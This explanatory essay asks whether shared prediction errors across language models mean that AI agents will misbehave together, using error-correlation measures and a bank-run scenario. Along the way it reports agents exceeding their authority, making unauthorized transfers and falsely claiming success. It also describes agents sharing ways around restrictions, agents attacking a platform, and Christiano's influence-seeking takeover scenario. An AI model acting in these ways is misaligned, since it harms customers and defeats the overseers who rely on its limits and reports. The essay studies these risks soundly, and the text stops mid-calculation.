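# Whether shared prediction errors mean that AI agents will misbehave together

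## Shared errors, shared failures and shared misbehavior

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their models separately, yet the models often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of these three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Such models now also work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, from repairing software to trading shares. Models that make the same mistakes might also do the same harm when they work as agents. If they do, a fault that looks rare in any one agent could show up in thousands of them on the same day, and using one company's agent to check another's would give little protection.

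Suppose a false report spreads that a mid-sized bank is insolvent. Thousands of its customers have handed their accounts to agents from four or five developers, none of which trained its agent on such an event. Each customer has told the agent to keep the savings safe and never to move more than a fixed sum without asking. Whether the bank survives depends on how many agents accept the report, how many then move money, and how many ignore the limit.

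Central bankers already worry about cases like this. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs, and drew attention to traders who rely on a small group of models with overlapping training data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had said in June that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). The experts in Crosman's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) consider such runs possible but unlikely, citing technical hurdles and the inertia of depositors. Those are reasons to doubt that agents will soon control many deposits, but they don't settle whether agents that did would act alike.

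### Failing a task and misbehaving

An agent here is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call it scaffolding in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in a run. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can follow different trajectories because the model picks its output partly at random.

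An agent fails a task when it does not achieve what the user asked, for any reason. It misbehaves when it breaks its instructions or constraints, or acts toward a goal its developers did not intend. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a bank really is collapsing, and an agent can save a customer's money through a transfer it has no permission to make. If it makes the transfer, it completes the task but misbehaves. If it asks for permission, gets no reply and lets the money be lost, it fails the task without misbehaving.

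Measurements show the same separation. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared agent runs by 16 models on plain tasks and on matching tasks with added hazards. Averaged over the models, agents overstepped their authority in 43.1% of runs with an authority hazard and in none of the plain runs. They wrote outside permitted bounds in 24.5% of runs with a boundary hazard, against 0.5% of plain runs. They falsely claimed success in 27.4% of plain runs, and in 61.4% of runs when the hazards were combined. Some agents mishandled a technical fault and still completed the task. A test using only the plain tasks would have recorded no breaches of authority, so it could not have shown whether two models commit that breach together. The averages can't show this either, because they don't reveal whether the models broke the rules on the same tasks.

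### Measuring errors in common

Two models have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same items more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Suppose models A and B are each wrong on 20% of the questions in a test, and both are wrong on 12%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the questions. The table gives the share of questions for each combination of right and wrong answers, with the share under independence in parentheses.

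| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 72% (64%) | 8% (16%) | 80% |
| **A wrong** | 8% (16%) | 12% (4%) | 20% |
| **Total** | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The phi coefficient (φ) summarizes such a table in one number. It is the joint error rate minus the rate expected if errors were independent, divided by the product of the two models' standard deviations, √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16. Here φ = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. φ is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the models err on exactly the same questions. In this example, B is wrong on 60% of the questions that A gets wrong, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

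Values of this size occur in practice. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent triage system with a φ of 0.612 and a joint error rate 3.53 times the rate expected if the agents erred independently. 57.2% of the errors occurred when the agents agreed, so a user who took agreement to mean the answer was correct would have missed more than half of them.

Correlation also limits how much agents' errors cancel out as more agents are added. If N agents each deviate from the right action with variance σ², and the average correlation between their deviations is ρ, the variance of their average deviation is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated both σ² and ρ for seven models facing 64 trading scenarios. They removed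 the part of each model's trade explained by the gap between price and true value, then correlated the remainders. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and adding models could not bring the variance of the average remainder below 0.010. The correlation was stronger between more capable pairs of models. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, though with only 21 pairs the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

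φ has two blind spots. It counts two models as wrong together even when they give different wrong answers, and it is silent about the cause. The table above would look exactly the same if a third of the questions were hard, each model had a 60% chance of missing a hard one, and the models had nothing else in common. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that difficulty explains a great deal. Across 27,842 test items the median agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.498; after an adjustment for the difficulty of each item, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. A smaller panel of ten models kept a slight positive dependence across model families, and a severe conflict between instructions multiplied joint failures by about 4.3.

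It matters little to the bank at first why the agents are all wrong. An event that is hard for every agent will produce many failures on the same day. But difficulty alone is no reason to expect the agents to all make the same mistake.

### From a shared answer to a shared goal

The argument from shared errors to shared misbehavior has to pass through three inferences, and each can fail.

The first step in arguing from shared errors to shared misbehavior is to infer that agents will fail the same task because their models give the same wrong answer. Two models may both answer, when asked, that a false report of trouble at a bank is true. But an agent using one model may then look up the regulator's notice, find no sign of trouble and leave the deposit where it is, while an agent using the other checks nothing further. A wrong answer matters less when later observations can correct it than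 when every later action builds on it. Agents can also fail together without sharing a wrong answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), and any agent that depended on them that day could have failed without its model making a mistake.

AI agents can fail at the same task without taking the same wrong action. Suppose that three agents all fail to keep a customer's savings safe. One empties the account without permission, another locks the customer out by repeating a failed login, and a third reports a transfer that it never made. A benchmark that scores only success or failure would record perfect agreement, even though only one agent withdrew money. The difference matters because ten thousand identical withdrawals can bring down a solvent bank, while that many different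 mistakes are a nuisance for customers and support staff.

Finally, the argument infers the same unintended goal from the same wrong action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why this is risky. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Before the move, an observer could not have known whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the place. A wrong action is ambiguous in the same way. If two agents both empty an account, one may have accepted a false report, while the other may have learned to protect account balances regardless of the customer's instructions. A correction from the regulator would stop the first agent, but the second would go on to break other limits in situations unrelated to banks.

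Ross and colleagues' market simulations show that a shared input can lead agents into the same error without any shared goal. They filled a simulated market with copies of one model and gave every copy commentary claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. With neutral commentary, every order had moved the price towards true value. Under the false commentary, the share of such orders fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the price strayed from true value five to seven times as far as in a market of random traders. The agents took the same wrong action because the commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, and they broke no rule by doing so. Because each market held copies of a single model, the result is weak evidence of how a mix of models from several developers would behave.

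A low φ would not rule out shared misbehavior either, because two models could disagree on most benchmark questions and still have picked up the same unintended goal from similar training.

### Who expects joint failure

Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, argue that one hostile prompt, unusual input or novel scenario can make every agent in a system fail at once. They call this monoculture collapse. They argue that the risk is highest when all the agents use the same base model, though different base models also share a basic architecture, much of their training text and similar methods of training on human feedback. In their invented example, a fraud-detection system uses five agents, all variants of one model. Criminals find a phrase that the model misreads, all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence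 because they agree. The analysis covers only agents inside a single organization. It is also mainly about unreliability, so it gives much better reason to expect shared failure than shared misbehavior.

Bengio and colleagues write that agents with the same base model or tools may show correlated failures, and that evidence from deployed systems remains limited.

Reid and colleagues' own account of how agents go wrong gives reasons to expect scattered failures. An agent can act differently under identical conditions, perform differently after small changes in wording, and lose track of its instructions as a task goes on. Over a long run these differences can compound, because each action changes what the agent sees next, and failures do become less consistent on longer tasks. On this view, two agents that start with the same misreading of the bank report could be doing quite different things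 an hour later.

But differences between runs offer limited protection against many agents misbehaving at once. Suppose the false report raises every agent's probability of making an unauthorized transfer from 1% to 30%, and chance alone determines which agents make one. Nobody could predict what a particular agent would do, and two agents would often act differently, but 10,000 agents would make about 3,000 unauthorized transfers instead of 100. The bank needs to know whether an event shifts all the agents' probabilities in the same direction, and differences between runs do not show this.

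One early source of this worry is *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which describes a "correlated automation failure" from which society could not recover. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, supposes that training might produce systems that seek influence, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Such systems would behave as intended only as long as that served them. In his scenario, a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then changes their incentives. A few systems go wrong and make the disturbance worse, and more systems fail in turn because conditions no longer resemble those of their training.

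Shared prediction errors play almost no part in this story. The systems fail together because they have similar incentives and because one system's failure creates the unfamiliar situation that the next one meets. Systems with entirely independent errors could still fail this way. A commenter on the post objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would therefore police one another. The commenter compared them to world leaders, who could all launch coups on the same day but are unlikely to do so without strong coordination. Another commenter replied that military commanders in China's warlord era had turned on the state in large numbers without much coordination. A table of shared wrong answers cannot resolve this dispute, because it concerns the systems' goals and what they expect of each other.

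### Evidence from deployed agents

The record of incidents has grown since Bengio and colleagues published their assessment in February 2026. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, 2026), Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors describe how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on public websites, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. They also mention a separate incident in July, in which about 700 agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In both cases many agents misbehaved at once, which is more serious than failing a task. But the agents on the message board apparently came from one developer and were in contact with each other. When one agent copies a trick that another has posted, their agreement doesn't show how similarly they would have acted without contact.

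Later in September, the news outlet Axios reported that tens of thousands of incidents were under investigation at OpenAI and elsewhere. Marcus (2026) noted in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most are not known to have caused real-world harm. With so many incidents, it is hard to treat misbehavior as a rare laboratory event. But the count does not show whether agents from different developers did the same thing in the same circumstances. Finding out would require records of what each agent faced and what it did, including agents that met the same situation and behaved properly.

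## Benchmarks of single answers

Most evidence that language models make the same mistakes comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Many models answer the same questions, and researchers often publish the models' answers, so it is easy to check how often two models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

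### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their benchmark scores. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. A leaderboard on Hugging Face had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For the third dataset, the researchers asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand.

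On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues measured error agreement, which is how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. A HELM question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match one time in three. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, random picking would give 12.7%, and the average pair matched 42.3% of the time. On HELM, 97.5% of pairs matched more often than random picking would, as did all pairs on Hugging Face. One Google model and one from the software company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

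Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because a well-written wrong option looks right, and two people who had never met would also tend to choose it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 for its three models, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models' average was 0.78 when questions whose answers might have been in their training data were excluded. But the human range comes from older research on other questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

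For the résumés, Kim and colleagues subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and measured how the differences correlated between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. That may be too high, because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings, so a résumé that the human underrated makes both models look too generous. They also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates by any standard.

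Some pairs agreed much more than others. A regression showed which features went with higher agreement, with the other features held fixed. The table's first two columns give the change in error agreement (0.05 means five percentage points), and the last gives the change in correlation.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (could be chance) |
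| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

On HELM, models' accuracy mattered about six times as much to whether they shared errors as having the same developer did. Buying agents from different companies would therefore provide less independence than it seems to, at least if the buyer picks the most accurate agent from each.

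The reason accurate models agree more is less clear. They may be converging on the same flawed picture of the world, or they may agree because of which questions they still get wrong. An accurate model has answered most of the easy questions correctly, so its remaining mistakes fall on questions with one very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Kim and colleagues warn that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that better models may choose the closer ones for that reason.

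Faulty answer keys do explain some of the most extreme cases of agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examines 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test behind HELM. All 37 missed the same 160 of its more than 12,000 questions. On seven of those, at least 36 models chose the same option. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so the models agreed because they had a good answer. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and they can't account for excess agreement that appears in nearly every pair of models.

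The excess does not depend on having a list of options either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities and let them answer with any number. Errors correlated at 0.59 between two different models and at 0.91 between two answers from the same model. By the averaging formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.59 means that 30 different models reduce error only as much as 1.65 independent ones would. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

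### Measures that adjust for accuracy and chance

Error agreement leaves out every question that only one model misses, while the phi coefficient ignores which wrong answer each model gave. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that takes in both. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, and define it as

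κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models put average probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the correct option and every question has k options, then

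c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1).

The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers agreement on a wrong answer, assuming that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

The two models from the earlier table are each wrong on 20% of questions and both wrong on 12%. If there are four options and each model is certain of its answer, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. The models agree on 84% of questions (κ = 0.54) if they choose the same wrong option whenever both are wrong, and on 72% (κ = 0.19) if they never do. CAPA distinguishes these cases, while phi is 0.5 in both. But CAPA stays above zero even when the models share no wrong answers, because they still tend to be right on the same questions.

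Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two multiple-choice tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. They also had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others, and every grader gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. A bank that used one company's agent to check another's could expect the same leniency towards errors the two agents share.

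A model that answers partly at random may get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next, and a benchmark that takes one answer per question can't show this. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models each question five times, across ten benchmarks. For every pair of models, they compared each of one model's five answers with each of the other's, giving 25 pairings per question. They then measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the pairings in which at least one answer was wrong.

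Suppose model A gives the wrong answer X three times and the right answer twice, while model B gives X twice, another wrong answer once and the right answer twice. Of the 25 possible pairings, both are right in 2 × 2 = 4, which leaves 21. Both give X in 3 × 2 = 6 of those, so the measure is 6/21, or 29%. Comparing only each model's most common answer would have given a yes or a no instead of a percentage.

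Tieman and Markou then subtract what chance would produce:

expected share = [pᵢpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)] × h.

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' error rates, and the bracket is the probability that both answers are wrong, given that at least one is. The factor h is the probability that two wrong answers match, estimated from the other 36 models. This is a better baseline than assuming that wrong guesses are spread evenly over the options, since a question with one very tempting wrong option gets a high h. But the bracket uses each model's overall error rate, as if its errors fell evenly over all questions, so questions that are hard for all models still inflate the result.

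That weakness affects their main finding less because it compares pairs of models that faced the same questions. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much further a file-compression program could shrink one model's text if it read another's first. The more it shrinks, the more patterns the texts share. After correcting for the mix of characters in the texts, they sorted the pairs by how different their patterns were. The excess of shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among pairs with the most similar patterns to 0.086 among those with the least similar. The relation was modest (an average rank correlation of −0.22), but it held on all ten benchmarks after they accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Hard questions alone would not make some pairs share more errors than other pairs of similar accuracy, so something about the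 models must contribute.

### Taking question difficulty into account

Every figure for excess agreement depends on a null model, an assumption about how independent models would answer. Kim and colleagues assume that independent models pick evenly among wrong options, and Goel and colleagues also account for each model's accuracy. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that both groups treat all questions as equally hard, and so count agreement that comes only from shared difficulty as excess. Garg also worked on the paper by Kim and colleagues.

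To let questions differ, Jo and colleagues use item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question its own difficulty, and estimates all of them together from the record of right and wrong answers. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

θⱼ is the model's ability. dᵢ sets how easy the question is, with higher values for easier questions, and aᵢ sets how strongly success on it depends on ability. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5. Under this null model, once the abilities and difficulties are fixed, one model's success on a question carries no further information about another's. Jo and colleagues subtract each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlate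 what is left over. Any correlation that remains is agreement that difficulty and ability don't explain.

As noted earlier, difficulty alone can produce a phi of 0.5 between two models' errors if a third of the questions are hard and each model has a 40% chance of getting those right and gets all the others right. If both models have ability 0, the hard questions have d = −0.25. Subtracting the expected score of 0.4 on a hard question leaves +0.6 for a right answer and −0.4 for a wrong one. These residuals are uncorrelated between the two models, so the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.

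Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the HELM data, with 72 models, and the Hugging Face data, with 451. They found strong correlations like those in the earlier work when the null model left out difficulty. Adding difficulty to the null model shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Zinner's adjustment for difficulty had a similar effect.

This does not necessarily contradict Goel and colleagues, who found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. They tested whether difficulty explains why agreement rises with capability, while Jo and colleagues measured how much agreement is left after accounting for each question's difficulty. Difficulty could produce much of the agreement but little of its rise with capability.

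But a null model can also explain away too much agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however strongly the models agree, there is a null model under which they are independent. They sort the questions by exactly which models got them right, which gives at most 2^m types for m models. They then set each model's probability of success on each type to 0 or 1, matching its actual results. Given the type, every outcome is certain, so no correlation remains, and even two copies of the same model would count as independent.

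Nobody would propose that null model, but the steps towards it look reasonable. An analyst might allow each model separate abilities for mathematics and reading, then for algebra and geometry, and so on. When Jo and colleagues raised the number of abilities per model from 1 to 64, the leftover correlations shrank towards zero. No calculation can determine where to stop, so the analyst has to decide in advance which kinds of agreement are ordinary and which are a sign that the models are too alike.

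Jo and colleagues also point out that their result depends on estimates of question difficulty from the same models whose agreement is being tested. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, they all miss the same questions, and the method attributes those errors to difficulty instead of similarity between the models. To test this, the researchers fitted the null model to only the OpenAI models on HELM. These probably share much of their design and training, yet their leftover correlations were no more than noise. As the researchers added models from other developers, some of those models solved the supposedly hard questions, and the correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. The same thing happened with 40 income-prediction programs that all used one statistical method.

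The low correlations on HELM therefore have two possible explanations, and Jo and colleagues say they cannot choose between them. Either the models are close to independent once difficulty is accounted for, or they are so alike that the method wrongly attributes their shared failings to question difficulty. On Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, they conclude that some excess similarity is real. A version of the method with two abilities per model split the models into two clusters, which matched who had built the models and from what, rather than subject skills such as mathematics or reading. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) supports this on a smaller scale. After a similar adjustment, the strongest remaining correlations among 276 pairs were between two models from the Phi family and between two from the Llama family.

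The dispute affects when the bank should expect shared failures. The main analysis by Jo and colleagues counts every answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that attracts all the models is treated as a feature of the question, even though the models still choose it. If shared errors come from such misleading options, agents should fail together mainly when a new situation contains one, and careful people would often make the same mistake. A competent bank could look for these cases beforehand. If the errors come from the models' common origins, agents could fail together in situations that people find easy, and nobody would know which situations to check.

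### From pairs of models to whole populations

All of these measures compare models two at a time, but the bank needs to know how often every developer's agents fail at once. Pairwise figures are not enough to determine this, as an example with three models shows. The example uses two tests of 100 questions each.

| Questions | Wrong on the first test | Wrong on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | nobody | only A |
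| 26–50 | A and B | only B |
| 51–75 | A and C | only C |
| 76–100 | B and C | A, B and C |

On both tests, each model is wrong on 50 questions and any two models are both wrong on 25, the number expected if their errors were independent, so phi is 0 for every pair. Yet on the first test the three models are never all wrong on the same question, so a customer who asked all three would always get at least one right answer. On the second test, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions.

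Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the general result: with three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine the rate of joint failure. The paper also gives a simple way for a large gap to arise. Suppose that with probability π a question defeats every model, and that otherwise each model errs independently with probability α. The chance that all m models are wrong is then

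β = π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

Suppose π is 5% and α is 20%. Each model is then wrong on 24% of questions, and phi for any pair is only 0.17. β is 8.8% with two models and just above 5% with ten, and it never falls below 5% however many models are added. If ten models with the same error rate erred independently, they would all be wrong on fewer than one question in a million. Models can therefore have a low pairwise correlation and still all fail together on a persistent share of questions.

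Chen measured this on 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Chen then fitted a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical tool that models the joint behavior of many variables from their pairwise correlations. It predicted that all the models would be wrong on 2.1% of problems, so the observed rate was about two and a half times the prediction. There was no gap for two models, and it grew as more models were included.

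The prediction is sensitive to how one measures correlation. Phi averaged 0.53 across the pairs. Using that value directly in the copula, a mistake Chen made at first and then corrected, gives a prediction of 0.16% and makes the gap look 32-fold. The copula needs the correlation between the continuous tendencies assumed to underlie the right and wrong answers, which was 0.78. Even the corrected gap is based on 17 problems, with a 95% interval for the joint failure rate of 3.0% to 8.1%, so a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably. But 13 joint failures on 298 harder mathematics problems, and a similar pattern in a small set of programming problems, make it unlikely that the effect is only an artifact of MATH-500.

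The result was quite different on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Chen had answers from 52 models for 130 of those questions, and at least one model was right on every question. The subject does not explain the difference, because when Chen removed the options and asked for answers in the models' own words, there were 10 questions out of 79 that no model answered correctly. Average accuracy on the questions and models common to both versions fell from 66% to 51%. With four options, at least one model in a large group will usually pick the right one, if only by luck. An agent in an unfamiliar situation rarely has a short list of actions that includes the right one, so the open-ended results are more relevant.

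A copula sometimes works well. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a copula closely matched how many of 12 models failed together on a multiple-choice medical test. That is compatible with Chen's finding, since Chen saw little or no gap when the group was small and the models chose from a list of options. The 12-model comparison also counts how often three, six or nine models fail together, whereas Chen's headline figure covers only the case in which all of them do. The fuller count is more useful for thinking about the bank, because a bank can collapse long before every agent has made the same mistake.

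In practice, too, models can often share a wrong answer but rarely all fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, much more often than on HELM. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Fifteen agents that erred like these models would rarely all be wrong on the same question, but those that were wrong would mostly give the same wrong answer. On MATH-500, Chen recorded only whether answers were wrong, so in each of the 17 joint failures the models might have made one shared mistake or dozens of different ones.

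### From answering questions to acting

A benchmark gives every model the same short list of possible answers, and the list itself can create agreement. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine questions from a reading test without the passages they referred to, 1,200 times each. On three of them, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the questions too, the model still strongly preferred some options over others. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* reports that three models each chose one particular letter more than half the time. Two models that share such habits can appear to share a belief. An agent handling a customer's savings writes its own commands, so two agents can differ in far more ways than two models choosing among four letters.

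A benchmark question ends with the model's answer, whereas an agent goes on to act and may correct its mistake or build on it. Tieman and Markou, who tested models without tools or a harness, expect that memory, tools and feedback could amplify or suppress the differences between models. They suggest testing records of agents' actions next. Until someone compares those records, a 60% error agreement is weak evidence of how similarly two agents will behave twenty steps into a task.

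Benchmarks of single answers are a poor guide to misbehavior in particular, because a wrong answer has no effect outside the test and the model gains nothing by giving it. Suppose that two models are asked whether an agent may move more of a customer's money than agreed without permission, and both correctly answer no. The benchmark would record no error by either model, and so no shared error. But if both were acting as agents, and the customer's savings seemed about to be lost and the customer did not reply, both might make the transfer anyway, even though they know the rule against it.

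## A model of errors over many steps

An agent looking after a customer's savings might take fifty steps to read messages, check balances and fill in forms. Suppose that at each step two agents choose the same action with probability 95%, given that they have matched so far. The probability that they match on all fifty steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. Agents that almost always agree on the next action will therefore rarely follow the same trajectory through a task this long, but that doesn't by itself show that long tasks remove the effects of errors their models share.

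But the 7.7% applies to paths, while the bank's survival depends on outcomes. One agent might read the news before checking the balance and another after, and both might then empty the account. If most paths lead to the same outcome, agents can reach it together without matching at every step. Yet two agents that match on 49 of 50 steps will reach different outcomes if they differ on the step that sends the money.

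### Why separate runs fail together

As with benchmark questions, differences in difficulty alone can make two runs fail together more often than chance would suggest. Let f be the probability that a run fails a particular task. It varies from task to task, with average p. If two runs of the same task are independent, both fail it with probability f². Averaging over all the tasks gives

P(both fail) = p² + Var(f).

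Here p² is the rate expected under independence, so the variance of f is the excess. As with phi, dividing the excess by the variance of a single run's result, p(1 − p), turns it into a correlation:

outcome correlation = Var(f) / [p(1 − p)].

Suppose two runs have nothing in common except the task, and each fails with probability 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.1 on the other half. Each run fails 50% of the time on average, so if their failures were independent across all tasks, both would fail in 25% of cases. Instead, both fail in (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 41% of cases. The variance of the failure probability f across tasks is 0.16, so the correlation between the two runs' failures is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

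Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this result for computer programs written by separate teams. They proved that such programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which they thought unlikely in practice. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods. For two different agents A and B, their version reads

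P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(f_A, f_B).

The covariance is positive if the tasks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It can be negative if the tasks that are hard for B tend to be easy for A. When it is negative, the two agents fail together less often than independent agents would.

The correlation depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the agents. On the hard half of the tasks in the example, f is always 0.9, so the correlation is zero, yet both runs fail 81% of the time. The correlation can also be low when many agents misbehave together in a rare situation. If one situation in a hundred contains the false report from earlier, which leads about 3,000 of 10,000 agents to make an unauthorized transfer, the correlation between two agents' transfers over all situations is only 0.07.

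### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. This would be very reliable if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

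Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed on two of those inputs. About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. One of these faults was checking only for an angle of zero when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, although they also do when the angle is 180 degrees.

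However, a shared mistake did not always lead to shared failures. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs, because the rest of each program's code determined when the mistake caused a failure.

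Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got a similar result. They gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 models, and had each model write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

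The agents had different harnesses, models and programming languages, so they must have taken different paths. Even so, of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from the same agent, it was 34 of 52. This is fairly strong evidence that a shared error can persist through long periods of separate work. But it comes from a single, decades-old specification. Each combination of agent, model and language also produced only one program, so nobody knows whether a second attempt would have repeated the mistake.

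Using several programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority output of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But correlation prevents the much larger improvement that independent failures would give. In an example by Eckhardt and Lee, a program fails on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input causes more than a tenth of all programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation in input difficulty that the example assumes, achieving that failure rate takes 17 programs.

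### Traps and slips

The formula treats a task as a single event. To see what happens as tasks get longer, suppose that each step has a 0.5% chance of containing a trap, a feature of the task that makes every agent go wrong. An example is a forged notice that no model recognizes as forged. At each step, each agent also has a 0.5% chance of a slip, a mistake that doesn't affect the others. One trap or slip ruins an agent's run.

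Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one trap is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39.4%, and each agent has the same chance of slipping at least once. Chen's formula for joint failure, with π and α both equal to 0.394, then gives

P(one agent fails) = 0.394 + 0.606 × 0.394 = 63%, and

P(both fail) = 0.394 + 0.606 × 0.394² = 49%.

The same calculation for other lengths gives the following.

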